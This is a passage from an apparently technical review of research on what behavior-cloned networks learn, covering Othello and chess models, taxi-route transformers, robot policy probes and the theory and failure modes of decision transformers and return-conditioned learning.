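To learn how the full-sized network turns the board into legal moves, Singh and colleagues tried to describe each neuron with a short decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the board. One neuron from earlier work follows roughly this rule: if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer, a short tree accounted for at least 70% of the neuron's variation. The researchers then switched off the neurons that detect a particular pattern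 making a square legal. For squares outside the middle of the board, this cut the square's probability to under 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases where that pattern made the square legal, and in 0.8% of cases where a different pattern did. The network must have other ways to recognize legal moves, since its prediction usually survived, but part of its computation resembles the rules its teacher followed.

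Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models of different designs on Othello games and found that they learned similar board features, so the board representation doesn't seem to be specific to one network. Othello-GPT is therefore good evidence that cloning can produce a world model even when neither the teacher nor the clone plays to win.

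### Human players and taxi routes

Li and colleagues also trained a version on about 112,000 human championship games, whose players presumably wanted to win. This version represented the board less accurately. Its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time, and the best probe misclassified 9.4% of squares.

The clone of the champions took more of the board into account than the clone of the random player. Li and colleagues changed the network's internal representation of one square at a time and measured the effect on the predicted move. In the random player's clone, almost the only squares that mattered were those that made the move legal. In the champions' clone, many other squares mattered too. Strong moves depend on the whole position, so this result makes sense, but it doesn't show that the clone shares the champions' aim. The clone could have picked up only their habits, since a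 rule such as "take a corner when you can" also depends on squares that have nothing to do with legality.

The comparison between the two versions isn't quite fair, since the random player supplied more than a hundred times as many games. Vafa, Chen and colleagues ran a larger comparison using the streets of Manhattan in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). Each training sequence listed a starting point, a destination and then turns such as "east, north". One set of sequences contained shortest routes, a second contained routes that would be shortest if traffic changed the effective length of some streets, and a third contained random walks.

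All three clones passed the usual tests for having learned the map. Nearly all their predicted turns were legal, and a linear probe identified the current intersection from their activations with 91%, 92% and 99% accuracy. The clone trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places.

Vafa and colleagues then applied two stricter tests. In the first, two different routes led to the same intersection, with the same destination. A network with a coherent map should accept the same sequences of turns after both routes, so it failed if it accepted a sequence after only one. In the second, the routes led to different places, and the network had to recognize sequences of turns that were possible from one place but not from the other. Finally, they introduced detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with another legal one picked at random.

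| Training routes | Training sequences | Recognizes the same place | Tells places apart | Valid trips, 1% detours | Valid trips, 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 2.9 million | 10% | 20% | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest with traffic | 31 million | 5% | 24% | 52% | 3% |
| Random walks | 91 million | 50% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

The second test is biased against clones of efficient drivers. It counts every legal sequence of turns as correct, but a perfect clone of a shortest-route teacher should give roundabout sequences a probability close to zero, so it would score badly even if it had a perfect map. The detours are a fairer test because any legal route to the destination counted as a success. They also show why the random walker was the better teacher. Random walks are full of wrong turns, so they include examples of how to continue after one, which a driver who always takes the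 shortest route never provides.

The amount of data and the size of the network may also have helped. There were about 30 times as many random-walk sequences as shortest-route sequences, and the network trained on them was 17 times as large. But a network of that same larger size was trained on the traffic routes, with about ten times as many sequences as the shortest routes, and it did no better than the network trained on the shortest routes. The variety of the routes therefore seems to have mattered more than their number.

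Even the best clone didn't represent the street map properly. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a map from its routes, they had to add streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. They also reconstructed a map from correct routes with random mistakes added at the clone's error rate. That map was much closer to the real one, so the clone's errors weren't just random mistakes.

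The two Othello networks differed in a similar way on the same tests. The clone of the random player recognized 98% of the cases in which two openings led to the same board, while the clone of the champions recognized almost none. When 10% of moves were replaced at random, the random player's clone still produced a fully legal game 97% of the time, compared with 5% for the champions' clone.

The quality of a clone's world model is thus a poor guide to how purposeful its teacher was. A purposeful teacher encounters fewer kinds of situation, so its clone can predict the teacher well with a worse model. This is consistent with the theorem that general agents contain world models, because the theorem applies only to agents competent at a wide range of goals, and the shortest-route clone lost its competence after a few wrong turns.

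In the taxi experiment, cloning an aimless teacher also produced a kind of goal-directed behavior. The teacher walked randomly through the city, but each sequence was labeled with the place where the walk ended. Given a new destination, the clone produced a legal route that ended there 99% of the time. It had learned from the recordings which turns tend to come before arriving at a given place.

### A shortcut for finding shortest paths

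A clone of a route planner might learn the planner's procedure or some other way of predicting its answers. Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) studied this question on a much smaller problem in *Spectral Journey*. They gave a transformer a list of connections between up to ten points, a start and a target, and trained it to output a shortest path computed by a standard program. A transformer with two layers was right 99.42% of the time on new sets of connections, but one layer wasn't enough.

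The researchers found no evidence of a standard search procedure, such as one that spreads outward from the start. Instead, the first layer seems to give each connection a position in space, so that connections a few steps apart end up close together. The second layer focuses on the connections at the current point and at the target. The network then appears to follow whichever current connection is closest to one of the target's.

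The positions resemble those that spectral graph theory calculates from a matrix recording which connections share a point. Suppose five points, A to E, lie in a row. On the most important axis, the connections AB, BC, CD and DE get the positions 1, 0.71, −0.71 and −1. To get from C to E, the network can follow BC or CD. E's only connection, DE, is 1.71 away from BC and 0.29 from CD, so the network should go to D.

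Cohen and colleagues wrote this rule as an ordinary program, and it found a shortest path in 99.32% of the test cases. In one of their transformers, the distances between connections correlated at 0.92 with the spectral distances. The rule also helped predict which networks could learn the task. Ten points can have up to 45 connections, which should take more than 45 dimensions to represent fully. Networks with 64 dimensions learned the task, but those with 32 learned it only when the researchers limited the number of connections. This is good indirect evidence for the rule, though an intervention that moved a connection inside the network and changed its route accordingly would be stronger.

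So this clone copied a planner's answers without copying its procedure. It appears to score the available next steps by their estimated distance from a target and take the best one, rather than try out complete routes. This arguably meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition of search, though the search covers only one step. The teacher isn't the only influence on what a clone computes. Cohen and colleagues cite other researchers who found a step-by-step mechanism in a six-layer network trained to find paths in trees.

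### A chess network that learned from search

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine in which a neural network suggests promising moves and a search program explores what might follow. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search program. The network processes a position once and assigns a probability to every legal move. It still reaches a rating of more than 2600 on the website Lichess.

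This network learned by supervised training on the results of searches that an earlier version of Leela had run. It is therefore partly a clone of an optimizer, though it also learned to estimate the chances of a win, draw or loss. Jenner and colleagues point out that the usual training method for such engines is similar, because it trains the network to match the outcome of its own search. Leela's network had to predict the search results from the position alone, whereas procedure cloning also gives the network the intermediate steps of a search during training.

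Jenner and colleagues looked for signs of look-ahead using chess puzzles with one winning move. In one example, White moves a knight to g6, where a black pawn has to capture it. White's rook then moves to h4 and gives checkmate. Giving up the knight makes sense only because of the rook move. If the network looks ahead, what it computes about h4 should affect its decision to play the knight to g6.

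The network stores separate activations for each square of the board, so the researchers could test this. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board that altered the network's preferred move but barely affected a weaker network. They then copied the activations for one square at a time from the altered board into the original puzzle. In the tenth layer, copying the square of the third move (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the square of the first move, the largest effect from any other square in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

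Jenner and colleagues also found a component that often carries information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. Cutting this connection reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, while cutting the component's 4,095 other connections had a much smaller effect. Other components match the way a knight, bishop or rook moves, and seem to compute what a piece could do once it reaches its future square. A simple probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% when applied to a network with random weights.

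These results are strong evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the current one. But the puzzles were far from typical. The researchers kept about 22,500 out of 900,000, choosing ones that this network solved and the weaker one didn't. In 83% of those, the opponent replied by moving to the square the player had just moved to, as in the knight example, and the effects were weaker in the rest. The network may use look-ahead much less often in ordinary positions.

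Unlike the Sokoban agents, which learned to plan from reward, Leela's network learned to look ahead without trial-and-error training. Reward still influenced it indirectly if earlier versions of the engine learned from winning and losing. But a network can learn to look ahead by imitating the results of a search, at least when the task and training data are suitable.

Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so they didn't test whether the network compares several lines, which they regard as the mark of search. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended their work to later moves. The fifth move affected the network's choice in many types of puzzle. A probe predicted the square of the seventh move better from the trained network than from a random one, but its accuracy was low. How strongly a future move mattered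 depended on the pattern of squares in the puzzle, and some components of the network mattered more when checkmate was near.

Cruz also examined 609 puzzles with two good first moves, A and B, to which the network assigned about equal probability. Disrupting the activations at the square of B's follow-up move often raised the probability of A, and disrupting those at the square of A's follow-up move often raised the probability of B. So the network seems to process more than one line.

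This doesn't yet show that the network weighs the lines by their outcomes. Probabilities have to add up to 1, so anything that weakens the case for B makes A more likely, even if the network handles the two lines separately. Handling them separately could still be a form of search if the strength of each case depended on how well the line turns out, but it might instead depend on how closely the line resembles a familiar winning pattern. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The two lines in these puzzles were also about equally good. A more informative test would make one line turn out worse several moves later and check whether the network switches to the other for that reason.

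### Reading success from robot policies

Many recent robot policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, are clones of mostly human demonstrators. People usually have a purpose when they demonstrate a task, so the clones might carry traces of that purpose. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, tested whether the activations of such policies indicate how close a robot is to succeeding.

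They recorded 1,400 successful and failed attempts at simulated tasks and gave every frame a score. Frames from failed attempts got 0. In a successful attempt, the last frame got 1 and each earlier frame got 0.99 times the score of the next one, so a frame 50 steps before the end got 0.61. They trained linear probes to predict these scores. The table shows the best R² for each source of features. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and an R² of 0 means the probe did no better than always guessing the average.

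| Source of features | New attempts at known tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT (robot policy) | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Pi0.5 (robot policy) | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| DINOv2 (general vision model) | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Random projection | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Pi0 (robot policy) | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| The robot's own joint and body readings | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Fraction of the attempt completed | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of frames from the same task and time step, and a probe on Pi0.5 scored the correct frame higher 94% of the time, so the probes weren't simply recognizing the task or the time. But frames from the same time step can still look different. The plate may be near its target in one attempt, while in another the robot has dropped it, and anyone looking at the two images could guess which attempt was more likely to succeed.

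DINOv2 learned to represent images in general and has never controlled a robot, yet it scored almost as well as the best policies. A random projection, which only mixes its input using random weights, reached most of that score. Pi0.5's best features also came from the part that processes images. Much of the information about success is evidently in the scene itself, and a policy can preserve it without having a goal. If a clone of the wall follower had a camera, it might represent an exit sign clearly and still walk past it.

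Pi0 is an exception, because its activations contained little readable information about success. Zhang and colleagues suggest this information may get lost where a network specializes in producing actions. If so, it is weakest where we would expect it to be strongest in a policy that chose actions by estimating success.

If an estimate served the robot's goal, it should also change when the goal does. Zhang and colleagues tested this by keeping the image the same and swapping the instruction. The probe gave the original instruction the higher score in only 53.7% of pairs, and with another probe or layer, the swapped instruction scored higher on average. In a different set of simulations, the probes reached an R² of up to 0.87 on known tasks, but their R² on new tasks was negative, which is worse than guessing the average. So the probes seem to measure what success looks like in particular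 tasks and barely track whether the scene suits the instruction.

The researchers used a probe to choose better actions. At each decision, they sampled 16 possible movements from Pi0.5 and simulated the first few steps of each. If any succeeded immediately, they chose the successful movement with the highest probe score. Otherwise, they chose by the sum of the probe's score and the simulator's reward. At pushing a plate, the policy succeeded 26.7% of the time on its own, 33.7% with a random choice among the 16 movements, and 44.3% with this method. For placing a bottle in a wine rack, the corresponding rates were 35.7%, 36.0% and 44.0%. The success rate for opening a drawer hardly improved.

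Some of this gain may have come from the simulator, which showed the immediate result of each option. The comparison with random choice doesn't separate the simulator's contribution from the probe's. Even if most of the gain came from the probe, the researchers generated the options, predicted their results and ranked them. The policy, simulator and selection rule together form an optimizer, but that doesn't make the policy itself one.

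Changing the activations would test more directly what the policy does with this information. *RoboIRS* (2026) describes a method that trains a linear classifier to distinguish the activations of successful and failed attempts, then uses the result to steer the policy while it acts. But even successful steering would not show that the policy estimates its chances of success. The direction that separates success from failure might correspond to something as simple as a firmer grip, which would help with or without such an estimate.

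### The missing comparison

Some of the teachers above were scripts, such as short programs that generate random Othello moves or compute shortest paths. None was a controller like the wall follower, whose rules achieve something without representing it. Nobody appears to have cloned such a controller, trained an RL agent with the same architecture on the same task, and compared what the two networks represent. The NetHack and BabyAI studies trained matching cloned and RL policies but compared only their performance.

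The closest recent work, *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, 2026), is also about performance. Park and Levine wrote scripts for 28 simulated robot tasks. Each script picks grasping points and intermediate positions at random, joins them with a smooth path, and sometimes makes a mistake and recovers. The scripts can produce up to 200,000 steps of data per second, so the supply of demonstrations for training clones was practically unlimited. The study does not cover RL.

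Some of their results suggest how clones of scripts might work. The clones often kept improving at their tasks long after their error on new recordings had begun to rise, a sign of overfitting. In two tasks, clones trained on a smaller dataset did slightly better than clones trained on a larger one from the same script. Park and Levine suggest that an overfitted clone may find the recorded situation most similar to the current one and repeat the movement that followed, which would keep it close to states it was trained on. If they are right, such a clone would need to recognize reliably which situations are alike, but it would not need a goal or the script's rules. They leave a direct test to future work.

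Park and Levine also trained clones on inputs that contained the same information at different scales, for example with an object's coordinates multiplied by 10. The clones had almost the same training error, but their success rates differed substantially. To find out why, Park and Levine let each clone act and compared its actions with what the script would have done in the states the clone reached. Clones that had matched the script almost equally well in training now differed from it by different amounts.

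If rescaling the inputs can change how a clone generalizes, a difference between one clone and one RL agent may have little to do with reward. To make the missing comparison, researchers would need to train several networks of each kind and check that the difference between the groups is larger than the differences within them.

They would also have to control for the situations in each network's training data, since an RL agent encounters the results of many more mistakes than a clone of a reliable script does. If the RL agent had the better world model, this wider experience might be the reason. One remedy would be to have the script label the states that the RL agent visited, then train the clone on those labeled states. Both networks would then learn from the same situations, and only the training signal would differ.

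## Decision transformers: cloning plus a requested return

The taxi clone that learned from random walks could drive to a requested place because every recording included the place where the walk ended. A *decision transformer* applies the same idea to reward. It is a transformer trained to predict each recorded action from an input that includes how much reward came afterwards. When a user later requests a high return, the model predicts the actions that went with such returns in the recordings. The policy can earn far more than its demonstrator, even if the demonstrator moved at random.

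### How the method works

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, write each recording as a sequence of three repeating items:

R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, …

Here s is the state, a is the action, and R is the *return-to-go*, the total reward from the current step to the end of the episode. If an episode's rewards are 0, 2 and 3, its returns-to-go are 5, 5 and 3. A program can calculate these once the episode is over.

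Training is behavior cloning with this extra input. The model receives the most recent steps, up to the current state, and learns to predict the action the demonstrator took. When the model is used, future rewards are unknown, so the user supplies the first return-to-go. After each step, a program lowers the return-to-go by the reward just received. If the user requests a return of 5 and the first two steps earn 0 and 2, the next return-to-go is 3.

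The loss weights all episodes equally regardless of return, so an episode with a return of 0 counts as much as one with a return of 100. A perfectly trained model asked for a return of 0 will act as the demonstrator did in episodes that had that return.

### Short paths from random walks

Chen and colleagues illustrate the method with a demonstrator that optimized nothing. They built a fixed network of 20 points with one-way connections and recorded 1,000 random walks of 10 steps each. Each step spent away from the goal earned a reward of −1, so a higher return meant a shorter path.

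In this experiment, the model also predicted the returns-to-go. At each point, the researchers multiplied the predicted probability of a path of k steps by (11 − k)¹⁰, a factor about 58 times as large for a two-step path as for a five-step path. They then drew a return from the reweighted probabilities, and the model predicted a move to match it. The resulting paths were almost as short as possible.

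Another experiment used random data from a task with three rooms. The first room contains a key, the second is empty, and the third has a door. The agent earns a reward at the door only if it picked up the key earlier. The table shows how often each method succeeded. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) is an RL method that learns from fixed recordings by estimating the value of actions.

| Method | 1,000 random episodes | 10,000 random episodes |
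|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Cloning all episodes | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Cloning only successful episodes | 69.9% | 95.1% |
| Decision transformer | 71.8% | 94.6% |
| CQL | 13.1% | 13.3% |

At a success rate of 3.1%, only about 31 of the first 1,000 episodes can have been successful. Cloning those episodes worked about as well as the decision transformer, which suggests that both methods benefited from distinguishing successful episodes from the rest.

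### What a request selects

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derive the policy that this training produces with unlimited data. As in plain cloning, the best prediction matches the frequencies in the recordings, but now separately for each return. Bayes' rule then gives

π(a|s, R) = β(a|s) × P(R|s, a) / P(R|s)

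where β is the demonstrator's policy. P(R|s, a) is the probability that the demonstrator earned R after taking action a in state s, and P(R|s) is the same probability averaged over the demonstrator's actions. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a version in which R is a list of several totals, so that a user can make requests about more than one objective.

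Suppose a random walker at a junction turns left or right equally often. It gets out in exactly five steps after 30% of its left turns and 10% of its right turns. A request for a five-step exit then selects the left turn with probability

0.5 × 0.3 / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.75

The model still turns right a quarter of the time. This does no harm in a maze where every move has a fixed result, because both sides have a five-step exit and the remaining request steers the later moves toward it.

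An action that never appears in the recordings has β = 0, so no request can make the policy choose it. The request only changes how much weight each recorded action gets.

### When success was luck

The formula doesn't distinguish between returns that the demonstrator's actions brought about and returns that came from luck. Suppose the recordings contain two choices in equal numbers. One always pays 5, and the other is a gamble that pays 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. If the user requests 10, the probability of gambling is

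0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1

The model always gambles and earns 1 on average. If asked for 5, it would have chosen the sure payment and earned 5, so the higher request leads to the lower return. More recordings wouldn't help, since the calculation already assumes unlimited data. The mistake resembles the self-delusion described earlier, because the model predicts its action as if the lucky outcome were certain.

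*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example in which even a modest request fails. One action always returns 1. Another returns 1 half the time but averages −2.5. If the recordings contain both actions equally often, two thirds of the episodes that earned exactly 1 used the sure action and one third used the gamble. A model asked for a return of 1 copies this mixture and averages −0.17.

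Paster and colleagues prove that a policy of this kind can reliably achieve a requested outcome only if the outcome reveals nothing about chance events in the environment. Their remedy sorts recordings into groups that carry no information about those events and labels each recording with its group's average return. In the first example, every gamble would be labeled 1 and every sure choice 5, so requesting the highest label would select the sure payment. On a scale where 1 is the best possible score, the remedy raised the score from 0.80 to 0.99 in Connect Four against a partly random opponent, and from 0.57 to 0.81 in the number puzzle 2048. They point out that most standard benchmarks involve little or no randomness, which hides the problem.

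Brandfonbrener and colleagues state more generally when a request will succeed. Let α be the probability that the demonstrator earns the requested return, and let ε be the largest probability that an action has an unusual result. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, an episode has H steps, and the request falls by the reward received at each step, then

requested return − average return ≤ ε(1/α + 2)H²

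Without randomness, ε is 0 and the policy gets the return the user requested, provided the recordings contain it. To apply the bound to the sure payment and the gamble, we divide all payments by 10. Then ε = 0.1, α = 0.05 and H = 1, so the bound is 2.2. The gap can't exceed 1, so this bound guarantees nothing here. The actual gap is 0.9.

Sometimes no request works well. In another of their examples, the good action succeeds 90% of the time but makes up only 10% of the recordings, while the bad action succeeds 10% of the time and makes up 90%. When asked for success, the policy chooses each with probability 0.5, because the demonstrator's preference for the bad action offsets its low success rate. The policy therefore succeeds half the time, whereas always taking the good action would succeed 90% of the time.

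### Joining parts of different recordings

Even without randomness, requesting a high return may not make the policy combine the best parts of different episodes. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step. In recordings that start at A, it reaches a junction after 2 steps and then takes 20 more to get out. In recordings that start at B, it takes 15 steps to reach the same junction but only 3 more to get out. The best route from A therefore takes 5 steps, and the recordings contain both halves of it.

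No episode from A earned −5, so training didn't determine how the model responds to that request. The data does include a return of −22 from A, but a request for −22 becomes −20 after two steps, and the model then takes the slow way out of the junction. An RL method that estimates the value of each state can learn from the B recordings that the junction is worth −3, and from that work out that A is worth −5.

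Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the failure occurs in a similar example even with unlimited data. They also tested whether a neural network could avoid the failure by generalizing, using a task in which it moves a point through a simulated room. A simple return-conditioned network succeeded when the demonstrator's usual move from the start already led toward the useful recordings, and failed when other recordings led it away from them. The decision transformer failed even in the easier case, because its input included the path so far and every recording that began with that path had continued in the wrong direction.

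*How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by requesting, at every step, the highest return that the recordings contain from the current state. The request is −22 at A and −3 at the junction, so the robot leaves after 5 steps. The simplest version can still miss the best route. If A also had a separate 10-step route to the exit, the request at A would be −10 and the robot would never reach the junction. Liu and colleagues prove that a version looking more steps ahead can find the best policy the recordings support.

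Chen and colleagues' path-finding model did join segments of different walks in 15.8% of its paths. This may be because it generated a new return at every point instead of counting down from the first one.

### Imitating successes again and again

*Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) shows that recording a policy's episodes, labeling them with what they achieved, and training on them can make the policy worse. So even if one round of requests improves on the demonstrator, another round of training may not help.

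Suppose users send a robot to the kitchen and the office equally often. A left turn leads to the kitchen 80% of the time and to the office 20% of the time, and a right turn does the reverse. The robot already turns the better way 90% of the time, so it reaches the requested room in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of attempts. We now label each recording with the room the robot actually reached and train a new policy. Half of all recorded turns were to the left, so a request for the kitchen selects a left turn with probability

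0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

The new policy reaches the requested room only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time.

Eysenbach and colleagues explain the loss by dividing the method into two steps. The first pools all the recorded actions and discards which request led to each. The second gives more weight to actions that tend to produce the requested outcome. The second step always improves on the pooled policy, but pooling can lower the return by more than the second step raises it. In their example, the return fell by about 13%. They prove that repeating the two steps can keep making a policy worse, and that neither more data nor a larger network solves the problem.

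Their correction replaces the pooled probabilities with the robot's earlier probabilities for the same request. This raises the probability of a left turn to 0.9 × 0.8 / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.97. Pooling is also harmless if users request only one outcome while collecting data. Eysenbach and colleagues show that repeated rounds with exact updates then lead to the best policy for that outcome, and that the procedure is equivalent to an existing form of RL.

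### Plain networks and filtered recordings

A decision transformer differs from an ordinary clone in using a transformer and in being given a requested return. *RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) tested requests without the transformer by giving them to a plain two-layer network. This network was competitive with transformers and value-based RL in every group of tasks tested, though methods that rely on requests were comparatively weak on random data.

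The type of request also mattered. In mazes where a simulated four-legged robot must reach a target, Emmons and colleagues gave their network the target's location, and it outperformed the value-based methods. In similar mazes, Brandfonbrener and colleagues requested a return instead, and the value-based methods did better. Every successful run in these mazes earns the same reward, so the return provides much less information than the location about which way to go.

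The request may not be necessary either. Chen and colleagues compared their model with clones of only the best recordings. Across eight datasets of simulated robot movement, the decision transformer averaged 56.1 points and a clone of the best 10% of the recordings averaged 56.7. The transformer did clearly better on Atari games with little data. In Breakout, it scored 267.5, while a clone of the best 10% scored 28.5 and a clone of everything scored 138.9. The weaker recordings therefore contained useful information too.

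*Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Omori, Dong and Ross, 2025) repeated the comparison on tasks where the reward comes only at the end. On nine datasets of simulated walking and running, a plain network that cloned the best 10% of episodes averaged 78.2, the decision transformer 75.4, CQL 40.8, and a network that cloned every episode 38.7. The gap between the first two is smaller than the typical variation between training runs, but the filtered clone had half as many parameters and trained in a third of the time. Omori and colleagues argue that when the reward only marks success or failure, the return-to-go only identifies which episodes were good, which a filter can do before training.

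### Whether the network responds to the request

The formula describes a perfectly trained model, but the request may have little effect on real ones. Chen and colleagues found that achieved returns rose with requested returns in every task, and almost matched them in some, including the running robot HalfCheetah. But *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) tested several kinds of decision transformer and found large gaps between requested and achieved returns. In HalfCheetah, achieved returns barely changed with the request. Differences in the recordings might explain part of the disagreement, since a model can learn little about requests from episodes that all earned similar returns. *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (2024) also reports that achieved returns don't match requested ones.

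As a remedy, Yang and Zhang train a second network to estimate the value of actions. They penalize the policy when a higher requested return leads it to an action with a lower estimated value, or the reverse. They note that some earlier methods trained the policy toward actions with high estimated values, and that these policies tended to pursue high returns regardless of the request. Depending on how training uses them, estimated values can therefore make the policy follow the request more closely or give it a built-in preference for high returns.

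Research on the internals of decision transformers has mostly examined small models. Chen and colleagues trained a version that also predicted its chance of success in the key-and-door task. It updated this prediction during an episode, and its attention (the weights that determine how much each earlier step contributes) concentrated around the moments when the agent picked up the key or reached the door. *Multi-State-Action Tokenisation in Decision Transformers for Multi-Discrete Action Spaces* (2024) also inspects attention and describes parts of the network that focus on individual actions. Attention patterns suggest which information a network uses, but confirming this would take interventions like those on the Sokoban agents.

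The forum post *Decision Transformer Interpretability* describes a one-layer model trained on the behavior of an RL agent in a small grid with moving obstacles. When asked for a return of 0.3, the model tended to earn about 0.8, so it kept much of the agent's competence even when asked for less. A follow-up, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)*, examines a three-layer model that was also trained on the behavior of a goal-directed RL agent. A goal inside such a model could come from the agent it was trained to imitate. A model trained on random walks would be more informative for our question, but nobody appears to have looked for a search or a ranking of options inside one.

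### What a script leaves to select

Requesting a return is useless if the recordings come from a single deterministic script in a task without randomness. The wall follower makes only one move in each situation, so β is 1 for that move and 0 for all others. Requesting any return that occurs in the recordings therefore produces the same move. Recordings from different mazes contain different returns, but still only one move per situation. If the user requests a faster exit than the script ever achieved from that point, the formula is undefined, and the network's response depends on how it generalizes.

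This changes if an engineer adds random moves during recording. Suppose the wall follower normally enters a certain dead end, but 5% of the time a random move takes it straight past, saving 10 steps. If nothing else varies, a decision transformer given a request for the shorter time makes that move with probability 1, so it can outperform the script it was trained on. Lowering the sampling temperature of a plain clone would instead remove the shortcut, because it suppresses rare moves whether or not they help.

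However, the recordings must contain enough useful accidents. In a maze with five such dead ends, only about one recording in 3.2 million (0.05⁵) skips all of them, so a million recordings would probably contain no example of the best route. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the number of recordings needed can grow exponentially with the length of the task. Value-based RL can avoid this problem because it learns from individual moves and doesn't need a complete episode in which everything went well.

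### Cloning a learning history

*Algorithm distillation*, a method from 2022, clones the process of learning instead of a finished policy. The training data comes from an RL algorithm learning many tasks from scratch, from its first clumsy episodes to its last skilled ones. A transformer learns to predict each action from the states, actions and rewards of the episodes before it. In a new task, it first acts like a beginner. As its own episodes fill the input, it predicts the actions of a more experienced learner, so its scores can rise while its parameters stay the same.

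Getting better with experience doesn't prove that the clone is an optimizer, because the learning rule it copies may be very simple. Suppose one of two slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the other 25%, and a script plays the same machine again after a win and switches after a loss. Its first choice is random, so it wins half the time. From the second play onward, it plays the better machine 75% of the time and wins 62.5% of the time. A clone that receives the previous choice and its result will improve just as quickly. Neither the script nor the clone needs to estimate which machine is better.

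The clone also avoids the self-delusion in the earlier slot-machine example, because a learner's choices depend only on its history, and the clone receives that history too.

Recording complete learning runs takes a lot of computation, so some variants construct artificial histories, for example by starting with random moves and gradually mixing in more from a skilled policy. Others use recordings of a random policy to show the transformer how a task works, then train it to predict a good action for that task. This action, the training label, comes either from a known optimal policy or from a program that estimates which recorded action led to the most reward. The random policy supplies only information about the task, and outcomes are compared when the labels are chosen.

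### The network, the data or the request

A well-trained decision transformer has information about consequences that a plain clone may lack. For two actions a and b, the formula implies

π(a|s, R) / π(b|s, R) = [β(a|s) / β(b|s)] × [P(R|s, a) / P(R|s, b)]

Someone who has both the decision transformer and a plain clone of the same recordings, which gives β, can work out which action makes a return more likely. But the transformer doesn't have to calculate these probabilities separately or use them to compare actions. In Chen and colleagues' fixed graph of 20 points, it could have stored a suitable move for each point and return.

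Varied tasks might require more. If the recordings were random walks through thousands of different mazes, the network would have to predict which first moves are associated with escaping an unfamiliar maze in 12 steps. A learned search could help with that, even though the demonstrator never searched. Hubinger and colleagues expected this kind of variety to favor learned search.

The filtered clones show that such a search isn't necessary for high returns. They matched decision transformers on many tasks, although their networks received no information about reward. Before training, a program ranked the episodes and discarded the worse ones. A decision transformer trains on all the episodes, and the return is chosen later. In the path-finding experiment, the researchers chose it by giving short paths more weight, so the network and the weighting rule together selected short paths.

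We can isolate the effect of the request by removing the preference for high returns. Suppose that in each state a program draws the request at random, with the same frequencies as the returns that the demonstrator earned from that state. The average of the model's action probabilities is then

Σ P(R|s) × π(a|s, R) = β(a|s)

where the sum runs over all returns. These are exactly the demonstrator's own probabilities. With random requests, an ideal decision transformer trained on random walks walks at random again, and it finds short paths only when someone requests them.
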